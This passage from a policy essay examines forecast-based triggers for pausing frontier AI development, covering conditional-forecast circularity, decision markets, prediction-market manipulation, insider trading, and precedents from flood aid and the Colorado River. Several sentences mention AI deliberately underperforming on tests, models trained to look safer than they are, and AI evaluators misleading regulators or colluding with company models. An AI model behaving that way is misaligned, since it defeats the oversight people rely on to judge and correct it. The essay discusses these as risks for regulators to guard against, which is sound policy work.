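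Suppose the supervisor wants to rescue banks whose health is below 50, and a rescue adds 10 points. A bank at 45 that traders expect the supervisor to rescue has the same share price as a bank at 55 that needs no rescue, so the supervisor can't tell them apart from the price alone. If the supervisor's own estimate of a bank's health is never more than 4 points out, it can use the estimate and the price together to separate the two cases and make the right decision. If the estimate can be 8 points out, the supervisor can't always tell the two cases apart.

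In general, the supervisor's largest error has to be less than half the effect of the intervention. If the error is just below that limit, there are also equilibria in which a supervisor who watches share prices intervenes too often. If it is well above the limit, no equilibrium exists, and in a simple trading model dealers refuse to quote prices. The problem disappears if intervention lowers the price of the security, because a low price then always indicates a weak bank. This happens, for example, when a supervisor forces a failing bank to sell its assets cheaply.

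A regulator that uses a market therefore still needs its own evaluations of AI to tell whether a low probability means that AI is far from the threshold or that traders expect a pause.

Bond and colleagues also find that watching both share and bond prices, or publishing the supervisor's own estimate, removes the unwanted equilibria, but neither helps if that estimate is poor. Publishing the estimate may also make it worse, since banks could become less open with a supervisor that discloses what it learns. Committing in advance to act on the price, which is roughly what a binding trigger does, can ensure that an equilibrium exists. But the supervisor then departs from its preferred decision across a range of bank health at least as wide as the effect of the intervention, which is 10 points in the example.

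The remedy that works even when the regulator has poor information is a second market on whether the regulator will intervene. Suppose everyone knows that a pause cuts the chance of AI reaching the dangerous capability by seven eighths. If forecasters put that chance at 5% and are certain there will be a pause, the chance without one must be 40%, so the regulator should act. If they are instead certain there will be no pause, the danger is only 5%. People could trade on whether a pause will happen, because a pause is public and easy to verify. But the calculation depends on how much a pause would cut the risk, which nobody knows.

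Traders may also have little reason to reveal what they know. Someone who learns that the chance without action is 40% might buy a contract on the crossing at 19 cents. If the purchase pushes the price to 20 cents and sets off a pause, the contract is then worth 5 cents, so the trader loses money despite being right about the danger. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, show that a government that learns from prices can weaken speculators' incentive to trade on their information in this way.

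### Asking what happens if nobody intervenes

The usual way out is to ask a different question. The rule becomes: act when

P(T ≤ t + H, given no new intervention) ≥ p

Forecasters can now report 40%, which triggers the rule, whether or not they expect a pause. Abaluck's test for ending a pause relies on the same kind of forecast.

The condition needs careful wording because research can depart from the plan without a regulator intervening, as when a company voluntarily slows down after an internal warning. A forecast that assumes the original plan estimates the danger if the company goes ahead. A forecast that allows for voluntary caution estimates less danger, and a company could keep that estimate low by promising to be careful. The first forecast seems better for a trigger, since a regulator can then decide separately whether to trust the promise.

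A forecast that assumes no intervention also doesn't show which intervention would help. Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would ideally know how each measure would change the risk, but expects forecasts of those effects to depend heavily on the measure's details. A forecast of what happens under current plans is better suited to showing that some intervention is needed.

According to Woodford, in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, central banks such as Sweden's Riksbank base their published projections on how they themselves intend to set interest rates. An AI regulator could similarly ask for a separate forecast for each measure it might take. Suppose the chance that AI reaches the dangerous capability is 40% with no action, 15% with a limit on computing power and 5% with a pause. A regulator that wants to stay below 20% chooses the limit and publishes 15%.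 Because the forecast already assumes the limit, the regulator keeps the limit in place and the forecast remains valid.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

A conditional forecast has a serious drawback. Once the rule triggers action, the condition is false, so nobody will ever learn whether 40% was right. The forecasts that led to action therefore can't be checked for accuracy.

The few crossings that still happen can make the trigger look less accurate than it is. Suppose it fires 100 times in situations like the example, across many companies and capabilities. About five crossings follow, so a critic can count 95 false alarms, although 40 crossings would have happened without the rule. Woodford shows that this can happen to any indicator. If a central bank responds perfectly to an indicator, the indicator has no statistical relationship with later inflation, and an analyst who looks only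 at the data would advise the bank to ignore it.

The missing scores can also encourage forecasters to report a lower probability than they believe. Suppose a regulator pays one forecaster 1 minus the Brier score, and nothing if the rule fires. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% earns nothing by reporting that, because the rule fires. Reporting 19% keeps the rule from firing and earns 0.78 on average.

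A fixed fee of 0.84 whenever the rule fires would correct this. An honest forecaster who puts the chance at exactly 20% expects to earn that much, so forecasters do best to trigger the rule if they believe the chance is higher and to report honestly if they believe it is lower. But the fee is the same for a report of 25% or 90%, so the regulator learns only whether the forecaster puts the chance above 20%. A forecaster who does no research can also collect the fee every month by always triggering the rule.

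### Leaving some decisions to chance

Decision markets are designed for this problem. Experts predict what would happen under each available action, and a decision-maker uses the predictions to choose one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, point out that only the predictions for the chosen action can be checked, which may give an expert a reason to steer the choice. They prove that experts have an incentive to make every prediction honestly only if the decision-maker leaves every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts predict.

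The less likely the regulator was to choose an action, the more weight it gives the resulting score. Suppose that when the forecast passes 20%, the regulator pauses development with a probability of 95% and does nothing with a probability of 5%. It scores the forecast only if it does nothing, and it multiplies that score by 20. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the forecaster's average score is the same as if the regulator never intervened, so the forecaster again does best by reporting their true estimate, whatever it is.

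Keeping forecasts honest in this way has serious drawbacks when the action is a pause. In the example, a 5% chance of doing nothing adds 1.75 percentage points to the chance of a crossing each time the rule fires. Cutting that chance to 1% reduces the danger but raises the multiplier to 100, so the regulator has to be ready to make much larger payments. If it also wants honest forecasts of what a pause would achieve, it has to order some pauses when there is no alarm. A 5% chance of such a pause each month would mean a 46% chance of at least one needless pause a year.

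After a catastrophe, a government would probably struggle to justify having received a warning and not acted on it because of a lottery. The lottery would also produce little evidence. With a 5% chance of inaction, the rule would fire 20 times, on average, for each forecast that anyone could score.

Randomisation is easier to accept for cheap measures. A regulator could pick at random which of several companies get an extra audit first, and compare what happens there with what happens at the companies still waiting. It could also randomise only when the forecast is near the threshold. If a measure costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 5, the cost-loss rule sets the threshold p at 20%. Failing to act on a 22% forecast then raises the expected total of costs and losses by 0.1, compared with 1 for a 40% forecast. Randomising near the threshold wouldn't show whether forecasts of 40% can be trusted,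 but it would give forecasters some reason to be accurate where a small error changes the decision.

A regulator that refuses to randomise can ask a single expert to recommend an action instead of predicting the effect of each one. Chen, Kash and colleagues also consider this approach in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. The regulator can reward an honest recommendation without a lottery, much as with the fixed fee. However, it doesn't get probabilities, and the expert must have no other stake in the decision, which rules out most people at AI companies.

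### When a company continues because its models look safe

Even an honest conditional forecast may not give decision-makers the probability they need. The absence of intervention is itself evidence about the risk, so the probability of a crossing given that nobody intervenes can differ from the probability that would result from a decision not to intervene.

Suppose a company will finish testing a new model next month, and the results are equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If development continues after the tests, the chance of crossing the capability threshold within the year is 70% after alarming results and 10% after reassuring ones. Forecasters put the chance that someone steps in at 90% if the results are alarming and 10% if they are reassuring.

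If nobody steps in, the test results were probably reassuring. There is only a 10% chance that they were alarming, so the probability of a crossing given no intervention is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10%, or 16%. But if the regulator decided today to leave the company alone whatever the tests found, the chance of alarming results would be 50%, and the probability of a crossing would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%. A rule with a 20% threshold would therefore be triggered only if it used the second probability.

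The company's own decisions have the same effect. It may continue its research because its models look safe, so a forecast conditional on the research continuing makes the research look safer than it is. The bias can also go the other way. If governments fail to intervene mainly when they are racing a rival, companies in a world without intervention are moving unusually fast.

The gap comes from information that arrives between the forecast and the decision. A regulator can narrow it by giving forecasters the latest test results and deciding within days of their answer. It can also reword the question, for example by asking forecasters to assume that a coin toss today has ruled out any intervention for 12 months. A real lottery would go further, since inaction decided by chance carries no information about the models, which is a second argument for randomising cheap measures.

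### Conditional questions at an AI policy workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried conditional questions on AI policy at a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The institute, a nonprofit, had just called for a six-month pause on leading AI development. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI took off and how much companies and countries cooperated. Experts identified and ranked developments that would make each scenario more likely, then matched about twenty of the most important with possible government policies or agreements between laboratories. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster then gave probabilities.

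One question was whether more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median forecasts were 51% and 68%, depending on hardware policy. The 17-point difference may reflect the causes of the policy as well as its effects. Governments might adopt strict controls on chips because AI had already become alarming, or because a few countries had gained firm control of the supply chain, and either could change the number of leading developers by itself.

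About 20 people took part, and only five or six answered a typical question, so one person changing their mind could move a median noticeably. Metaculus described the forecasts' resilience as low to moderate. By 2030, at most one of the two numbers can be compared with an outcome. The ranking of developments may be more useful to a regulator, because it provides a list of things to watch that doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities.

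### What forecasters can still be scored on

Some forecasts can be scored whether or not the rule fires. A pause stops a company from training its next model, but evaluators can still test the models it already has. A regulator can ask forecasters how a model that has finished training will perform on tests due within three months, and score every answer. Abaluck's question about how much a new model can speed up another's training would suit this kind of forecast. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a small neural network train about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled person, so the next question could be about a larger network.

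Forecasters should also state in advance what probability they would give a crossing after each possible result. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a crossing within 12 months, without intervention, at 15%, and would raise it to 35% after a speed-up of more than tenfold and lower it to 5% otherwise. These numbers are consistent only if the forecaster gives a speed-up of that size a one in three chance, since ⅓ × 35% + ⅔ × 5% = 15%. The regulator can score that one in three forecast within months and check that the forecaster revises the 15% as promised.

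Forecasts made before the trigger was close are also nearly free of circularity. The probabilities of a crossing with and without the condition can differ by at most the chance that the rule fires. If that chance is 2%, the two forecasts are within 2 percentage points of each other, and an intervention makes the outcome unobservable for only about one forecast in 50. Most of these forecasts will be low, so they are more useful for identifying forecasters who underestimate the danger than those who exaggerate it.

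Later forecasts provide a check in the other direction. Suppose forecasters repeatedly give a 5% chance that AI will reach some capability by a fixed date. If they are well calibrated, at most half of those forecasts should ever rise to 10%, because AI will reach the capability in a tenth of the cases that rise that far, and in no more than 5% of all cases. If nine in ten forecasts rise to 10%, either the early forecasts were too low or the later ones are too high. If the rule fires when the forecast reaches 20%, the regulator can discover this problem before the rule fires.

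## Guarding the trigger against manipulation

Checks like these can catch honest mistakes. But once a forecast can halt a company's work, some people will want to skew the projected date, either earlier or later.

| Who | Preferred direction | Why | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Down | A pause would cost it sales and part of its lead | Withholding test results |
| Developer that is behind | Up for the leaders, down for itself | It can catch up while the leaders wait | Publicising signs that rivals are close |
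| Advocates of a pause | Up | They think the danger justifies acting now | Joining the panel, or betting |
| Advocates of faster development | Down | They think a pause would do more harm than good | Lobbying for a stricter definition of the capability |
| Traders | Either | They hold contracts or shares whose value depends on the rule | Buying or selling contracts |
| Governments | Either | They may fear a rival country, or want to punish a company | Choosing the assessors |

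A developer that is raising money may want investors to expect rapid progress and the regulator to expect slow progress. The regulator can take advantage of this conflict by requiring developers to give forecasters everything they tell investors about future capabilities, and by asking them to explain any differences from what they tell the regulator.

### More places to attack than a measurement

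Companies can manipulate a measurement too. The AI Futures Project warns that they might make their AI deliberately underperform on tests of AI research. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on such tasks, and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to fail.

A forecast based on the same tests has this weakness and several more. An analyst can move the projected date without falsifying any data, by choosing which years to fit. With METR's time horizon, that choice helped move the projected date for reaching one-year tasks from 20 months away to 36. Whoever appoints the panel can change its median forecast by replacing one member. Governments can also adjust an official forecast openly, as US officials have done on the Colorado River.

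The wording of the forecast question may be the hardest part to protect. If the critical capability changes from completing one-year tasks to completing two-year tasks, the trigger fires one doubling time later (about four months at the recent pace), even though nobody has changed their view of AI progress. A developer that lobbies for the two-year wording may have good technical reasons, so outsiders will struggle to tell expert advice from self-interest.

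Using several inputs can also make a rule safer, because a rule that depends on one measurement fails completely if someone tampers with that measurement. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. Euronews (2026) reported that on April 6 the reading rose by 4°C in 12 minutes, while other sources showed different figures, and that one user made almost €30,000. France's weather agency suspects tampering and has filed a complaint (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). An AI rule would be similarly exposed if it relied on one benchmark that each company ran itself.

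### What it costs to move a price

Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade and raises the price of whatever people buy. One standard formula for setting its prices is the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a number b determines how much money it takes to move the price. Someone who bets against an event until its price falls from p to q pays

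b × ln(p / q)

With b at $10,000, pushing the price from 60% to 40% costs 10,000 × ln(1.5), or about $4,055.

The manipulator's expected loss is smaller than that, because the money buys about 8,109 contracts that each pay $1 if the event doesn't happen. If the event's true probability was 60%, those contracts are worth about $3,244 on average, so the expected loss is about $811.

Suppose a month's delay would cost a frontier company $100 million, which is probably low for a company that spends billions a year on computing power. The $4,055 expected loss is about 1/25,000 of that. For the expected loss to reach $100 million, b would have to be about $1.2 billion. A sponsor who funded a market maker of that size and opened the market at 50% could lose up to b × ln 2, or about $855 million. More liquidity can stop a hobbyist from moving the price, but it won't deter a company facing a pause.

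Pushing a price up can be cheaper still. If the contract is a bet on whether AI will cross the threshold without a new intervention, it becomes void when the regulator intervenes, and traders get their money back. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that manipulating such a market can end up costing nothing. With b at $10,000, raising the price from 10% to 20% costs about $1,178, which the trader gets back in full if the higher price triggers a pause. A trader who had also bet $10 million against the company's shares would make $1 million if the pause cut the share price by 10%. A developer that pushes the price down gets no refund if the rule doesn't fire, because the contract remains valid.

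The regulator could keep a fee on voided trades, but that would give honest traders a reason to stay away just when a pause seemed likely.

### Do other traders correct the price?

These sums assume that nobody pushes the price back, but several experiments suggest that other traders do.

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out the payout. Some received a bonus for a higher median price. The others knew which way these traders would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

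*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) then tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watched the market. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a hint that was right two thirds of the time. Manipulators earned a bonus if observers guessed a target value unrelated to the asset's true value. They tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

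Manipulators may even make a prediction market more accurate. In the model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009), someone who trades for reasons other than profit makes it more rewarding for others to find out the truth and bet against them. This can improve average accuracy if the other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants.

Deck and colleagues gave manipulators much better conditions. Their markets had eight ordinary traders with 300 units of money each. In most rounds they added one manipulator, who knew the true answer and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money. The manipulator's pay depended only on how badly a group of forecasters did, so trading losses didn't reduce it.

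Without manipulators, the correlation between average prices and the best estimate from all the traders' hints was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more money. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, and the forecasters did no better than chance. Inexperienced forecasters did worse than chance. Although the manipulators weren't trying to make a trading profit, they made one in almost 70% of their rounds.

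A company facing a pause resembles these manipulators more than the earlier ones. It is rich, knows more than the other traders, and cares far more about the regulator's decision than about its bets. In the earlier experiments, several manipulators shared the same goal, so each would have preferred to let the others pay for the manipulation. Developers might hold back for the same reason if a rule paused every company at once, but a company that faced a pause alone would get all the benefit of manipulating the market. Hanson and Oprea's argument also depends on traders being able to find out the truth, and most people who know how an unreleased model performs work for its developer. Still, Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each type and deliberately favoured the manipulators.

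Their results also suggest how to spot manipulation. Trading rose from about 16 trades a round to 26, and average prices stayed closer to 50. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the standing offers to buy or sell. Those offers remained informative, and the most successful forecasters relied on them instead of prices. A regulator could do the same, at least until manipulators learned to post misleading offers.

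### A field trial in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation in 817 live markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency they could convert into charitable donations. Many of the questions were about AI. They randomly moved each price up by 5 percentage points, down by 5, or left it alone.

The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

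Suppose a rule fires when the price reaches 20%, and the price would be 22% without manipulation. A trade that lowers the price by 5 points takes it to 17%. If the price then recovers at the average rate in the trial, it will be about 18% after a week and 19% after two months, so that one trade keeps the rule from firing for the whole two months.

Busier markets recovered faster, though none of the groups recovered fully. After a week, prices had moved back by 33% of the push in markets with an above-average number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. The figure was 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus and 23% for other questions. That difference could be due to chance, or it may have arisen because traders could see an independent estimate.

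Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars. Moving the price by 4 points cost an average of $15.72. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main trial, but some of the effect remained on every day they checked. They suspect that the same price change would last longer in a much larger market, because reversing it would cost more and traders might assume that such an expensive bet reflected real information. Very large price changes may fade faster because the resulting price looks implausible.

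Manipulation can also last in a well-known market. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied two years of trades on the 2012 US presidential election and found that one well-funded trader made a sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation.

### Trading on inside information

Most of the recent scandals in prediction markets are about inside information. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (May 2026) alleges that a Google engineer used confidential data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Gizmodo reports that an analysis of bets on OpenAI's products flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as likely to involve inside knowledge. Thirteen accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement of OpenAI's browser, had bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date.

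Such trades usually make a price more accurate, which is why Abaluck wants AI companies to run markets for their own employees. They endanger a trigger when the insiders can also influence the outcome. For example, an engineer who had bet that a model would not pass a test by Friday could win the bet by delaying the test until Monday.

US law covers only part of this problem. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan et al., 2026) explains that the main federal anti-fraud rule for these contracts doesn't ban all trading on inside information. In general, traders break it only if they deceptively obtain or use confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. So a company that traded on its own unpublished test results wouldn't necessarily break the rule, though it could be liable if it also made misleading statements that moved the price. Some trading platforms have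 stricter rules, but their penalties are small for a large company. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Kalshi suspended a video editor for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 of trades.

Government staff would also know about a pause before the public did. In *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, Tupikova (2026) describes charges against a soldier accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. A regulator should bar its staff and forecasters from trading AI contracts and AI companies' shares.

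Suspicion of manipulation can do damage even if nobody manipulates the market. In the experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers relied too little on prices when manipulators were present, and they also made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation. A regulator who distrusts the market could likewise ignore a genuine warning.

### How developers control the evidence

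A developer can mislead forecasters without publishing anything false, because most of the best evidence starts inside the company.

It can withhold results. This does little harm on a steady trend, since forecasters can extend the line from an older score, but it matters when progress speeds up. Suppose the capability index from the first section stood at 66 three months ago and was rising by 2 points a month. Forecasters with no newer score expect it to reach 100 in 14 months. If progress doubled to 4 points a month just after that score, the index is now at 78 and will reach 100 in five and a half months. A trigger with a 12-month horizon should have fired, but it hasn't because the forecast is still 14 months.

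A company can also make its progress look slower by delaying releases, because many public forecasts date progress by when models come out. If it uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, it appears six months behind where it is. The company may have good reasons to wait, such as unfinished safety work, and a rule that punished late releases would push companies to release dangerous models sooner. It is better to show forecasters the unreleased models.

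Selective benchmark reporting is harder to police. GPT-4 Turbo's developer, for example, could truthfully have reported that the model exploited 5% or 71% of one type of software flaw, depending on the supporting software. A regulator can reduce this selectivity by making companies name their tests, supporting software and level of effort before training ends, and then report every result. This doesn't cover unexpected abilities, because nobody can choose tests for them in advance.

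The AI Futures Project would like companies to share how they divide their computing power, whether they trained their models to appear safer than they are, and the details of any safety incidents. It doubts that companies will share this voluntarily, because it isn't in their competitive interest, so a government may have to require it.

### Defences and their limits

| Weakness | Defence | Limit |
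|---|---|---|
| Companies withhold or delay results | Inside access for auditors | Auditors may miss things, or misuse what they learn |
| Companies hide evidence from auditors | Penalties for concealment | A penalty deters little if the company is unlikely to be caught |
| Someone corrupts one source | Several independent sources | They may all depend on the same company data |
| A panel member exaggerates | A trimmed average | It can discard a justified warning |
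| A trader pushes the price | Prices averaged over weeks | The rule reacts more slowly to real news |
| Lobbyists target panel members | Undisclosed membership | Outsiders can't check members for conflicts of interest |
| Lobbyists change the question | A long notice period for new wording | A bad definition stays in force for longer |

Inside access is probably the most valuable of these, because panels, markets and fitted trends all improve with better evidence, but it also creates new insiders. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) covers a case at one of the world's largest accounting firms. The AI Futures Project suggests vetting auditors in advance, and notes that an AI auditor's memory can be wiped after an inspection so that it can't pass on trade secrets. However, AI evaluators might mislead the regulator, so people need to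 check their work.

Abaluck proposes that companies that deliberately hide evidence face large fines, loss of permission to train or release frontier models, and criminal charges. Regular audits would check that the evaluators' information was complete. If hiding a result saves a company $100 million and there is a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $500 million to make concealment unprofitable. If whistleblower protections raised that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $200 million would be enough. Proving that a company hid a result on purpose may still take longer than the warning horizon.

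A rule could use three sources and fire when forecasts from at least two of them pass the firing probability. If each source independently had a 10% chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least two were corrupted would be 2.8%. But if a panel, a market and a fitted trend all relied on the same test results, and those results had a 10% chance of being corrupted, the chance would still be 10%. At least one source should therefore have its own access to the models.

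A trimmed average mostly protects against false alarms. Suppose one member of a nine-person panel believes the probability is 15%. That member can lower the panel's mean by only 1.7 percentage points by reporting zero, but can raise it by 9.4 by reporting 100%. Discarding the highest and lowest answers removes most of the upward effect but little of the downward one. The regulator should still read the reasons behind an extreme forecast before ignoring it.

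Averaging prices makes a brief push much less effective. With a 30-day average, pushing the price down by 20 points for one day lowers the average by only 0.7 points. In the earlier example, a company that wanted to keep the price at 40% for 30 days, against traders who restored it to 60% every day, would expect to lose about $24,000. That is still trivial compared with $100 million, and the field trial suggests that traders may restore the price much more slowly. Averaging also delays genuine warnings. If the true probability jumped from 10% to 40%, a rule with a 20% threshold would fire ten days late.

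Companies can't easily lobby or threaten forecasters they can't identify. Abaluck would similarly keep companies from knowing which AI models evaluate them, to reduce the risk that the companies' own models collude with the evaluators. Keeping human forecasters anonymous is harder, because AI forecasting is a small field and members may talk. A company that challenges a pause in court may also have a right to know who made the forecast.

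As a compromise, the regulator could publish a pool of 60 qualified people and secretly draw 15 of them for each forecast. A lobbyist would then have to win over 12 people in the pool to influence an average of three panel members, whereas with a known panel three would be enough. The regulator could publish each panel's names and individual forecasts a year later, so that outsiders could look for conflicts of interest and see whose forecasts had consistently favoured one company.

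## What happened when other fields acted on forecasts

Some governments and aid agencies already let forecasts decide when they act, and several of these arrangements have run long enough to judge.

| Case | What officials forecast | How far ahead | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood aid in Bangladesh | The flow and height of the Jamuna River | 10 days, then 5 | A severe flood | Agencies prepare, then send cash |
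| Colorado River | Lake Mead's level on January 1 | Four and a half months | 1,075 feet or lower | Cuts in water deliveries |
| US Medicare | The share of spending paid from general revenue | Seven years | Above 45% in two reports running | The president must propose legislation |
| Central banks, 2012–2014 | Inflation | One to two years | About 2.5% | The bank may drop a promise to keep interest rates low |
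| Iran nuclear deal | The time Iran would need to make material for a bomb | One year | Less than a year | Limits on equipment and uranium, set in advance |

### Paying people before the flood peaks

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund normally pays for relief after a disaster has struck. In June 2020 it set aside $5.34 million to spend before severe monsoon floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), fixed the trigger, the budget and each agency's job in advance, so nobody would have to negotiate while the water was rising.

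The trigger has two stages. Agencies start preparing when flood models show, ten days ahead, a more than 50% chance that the river will carry over 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days, a flow expected once in five years. They can then spend small amounts on tasks such as checking recipients' phone accounts. They can spend the rest of the money only when Bangladesh's flood forecasting centre projects that the water will rise more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level within five days.

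The 0.85-metre threshold allows for forecast error. Hassan (2021) explains in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* that a once-in-ten-years flood reaches 1 metre above the danger level. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers lowered the threshold by 15 centimetres.

The readiness alarm came on July 4, eight days after the UN approved the plan, and the second trigger fired on July 11. The World Food Programme then sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each (about $53, or two weeks' spending on food). Pople, Hill and colleagues (2024) report in *The Importance of Being Early* that payments began on July 14, three days before the forecast peak, though the last went out on July 30. Similar payments for the 2019 flood arrived 100 days after the peak.

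The programme had hoped to pay 55,500 households. It paid through a single mobile-money company, so families without an active account there got nothing. Pople and colleagues used those families as a comparison group. They surveyed over 9,000 households by phone 10 to 12 weeks later. Recipients reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction, and their children were 3.8% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before. In a second survey of some of these households, recipients were 52% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood.

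These results compare early cash with no cash, so they don't establish that early cash is better than late cash. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum either around the time of a flood's peak or at least a month later. Before the later payments arrived, the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and about a tenth of a standard deviation lower on a measure of anxiety and depression. Once everyone had the money, the two groups did about equally well, so the gain from paying early was real but modest and temporary.

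The trial doesn't measure the cost of false alarms, because the researchers chose both groups of recipients before the flood. Hassan's back-test gives some idea of how common they are. Between 1987 and 2019, the readiness alarm would have sounded five times, but only twice before a flood that met the second trigger. The second trigger would also have fired in three years with no readiness alarm.

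The plan deals with this by keeping the cost of a false readiness alarm low, since agencies return whatever they haven't spent if the second trigger hasn't fired by the end of the season. If preparing costs 5% of a full payout, the three false alarms in the back-test would have cost 15% of one payout over more than 30 years. The plan also covers missed alarms. The second trigger releases the money even if the first never fired, although agencies then have less time to deliver it. In 2020 little of the money seems to have gone to people the flood didn't affect. About 81% of the people surveyed said the flood had affected them severely, and another 18% said slightly.

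Agencies also got better with practice. Checks on recipients had delayed the 2020 payments, so the agencies built an up-to-date register before the next activation, according to the Center for Global Development's *Cash Before Calamity*. When the trigger fired again in 2024, the World Food Programme paid almost 90,000 households at least a day before the flood.

The threshold has worked less well. The designers meant the 0.85-metre mark to indicate roughly a once-in-a-decade flood, but Hassan found that the river passed it in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Silt in the channel and climate change may both have contributed. The trigger then didn't fire again until 2024. An AI threshold could also lose its original meaning, for example if better safeguards made a given capability less dangerous, so somebody has to review it on a schedule.

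### Cutting water supplies on an August forecast

Few people have a reason to dispute a flood forecast when it brings them aid money, but water users on the Colorado River have more reason to dispute a forecast when it leads to cuts in their supply.

The US Bureau of Reclamation runs the Colorado River's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead. Every month it projects their levels for the next two years. Under rules adopted in 2007, the August projection of Lake Mead's level on January 1 determines how much water the downstream states get the following year. Circle of Blue's *Colorado River Forecasts Not a Crystal Ball* explains that the rule uses the "most probable" projection. That projection assumes a median inflow, which the river has an even chance of exceeding. In the general rule's terms, the warning horizon is four and a half months and the firing probability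 is about 50%.

The rule produced its first shortage declaration in August 2021. The Bureau of Reclamation's *August 2021 24-Month Study* (2021) projected that Lake Mead would start 2022 between 1,050 and 1,075 feet above sea level. Common Dreams (2021) gives the exact figure as 1,065.85 feet. Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot covers one acre with water one foot deep), or 18% of its yearly allocation, and Nevada lost 21,000, or 7%, according to JD Supra (2021). The cuts needed no vote because the states and the federal government had settled the amounts years earlier.

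The cuts show that a trigger can work on schedule and still set off a measure too weak for the problem. Arizona and Nevada together gave up 533,000 acre-feet, while the same August study lowered the following year's release from Lake Powell into Lake Mead by 750,000 acre-feet, from 8.23 to 7.48 million.

The forecasts also had a known bias. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Reclamation's 24-Month Study Lake Powell Projections* (Wang, Udall and colleagues, 2022) compared projections for Lake Powell from 2010 to 2021 with what happened. The August projection tended to overestimate the reservoir's year-end level, by as much as 10 feet. The September projection came within about 5 feet, so officials could have roughly halved the largest error by waiting a month. If Lake Mead's projections had errors of the same size, the lake could have ended the year at 1,070 feet after a forecast of 1,080, which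 triggers no action.

Projections for the second year were worse, overestimating the inflow by up to 7 million acre-feet. They relied on the river's behaviour over a 30-year reference period, which until late 2021 was 1981 to 2010. The official choice of years made a shortage look further away, because the median inflow in those years was 9% higher than it has been since the current drought began around 2000. Moving the period forward by ten years removed only about a third of the gap.

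The bias may persist. Kuhn and Schmidt (2025), in *Awaiting the Colorado River 24-Month Study*, report that at the end of July 2025 Lake Powell was 38 feet lower and held 28% less water than an earlier "most probable" forecast had projected. Scientists had documented the bias by then, but when a rule names a particular forecast, that forecast stays in use until the parties agree to change the rule.

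Officials have also changed which water the rule counts. In 2022, Lake Powell was approaching 3,490 feet, the lowest level at which its dam can generate electricity. The Bureau of Reclamation kept 480,000 acre-feet there that it would otherwise have sent to Lake Mead. When it set the cuts for 2023, it counted that water as if it were in Lake Mead, so the cuts were based on a higher level than the lake actually had. The Bureau had a fair reason, since the downstream states would otherwise have faced deeper cuts because of a federal decision to hold water upstream. But the adjustment also kept the official figure above 1,045 feet, the level at which California would have had to start contributing water.

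The agency that makes this forecast also operates the dams, so its own plans are part of what it has to predict. The August 2021 study included 181,000 acre-feet that officials had decided to release from smaller reservoirs upstream, enough to raise Lake Powell by about three feet. In 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation's *24-Month Study Projections* gave two "most probable" forecasts, one assuming a release of 6 million acre-feet from Lake Powell and the other 7 million. Publishing a forecast for each policy is an honest way to handle this circularity, but the rule then has to specify which forecast to use.

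The 2007 rules expire at the end of 2026. The agency projected that Lake Mead could fall to a record low of 1,036 feet that year, according to Good Morning America. The upstream states have proposed that releases after 2026 be set by the amount of water measured in the reservoirs instead of by a projection. Replacing the forecast trigger with a level trigger would end the arguments about bias but give water users less notice.

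### A warning that presidents ignore

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has a forecast trigger that fires often but changes almost nothing. Congress created it in 2003 to limit how much of the programme's funding comes from general revenue (mostly income tax) rather than payroll taxes and premiums.

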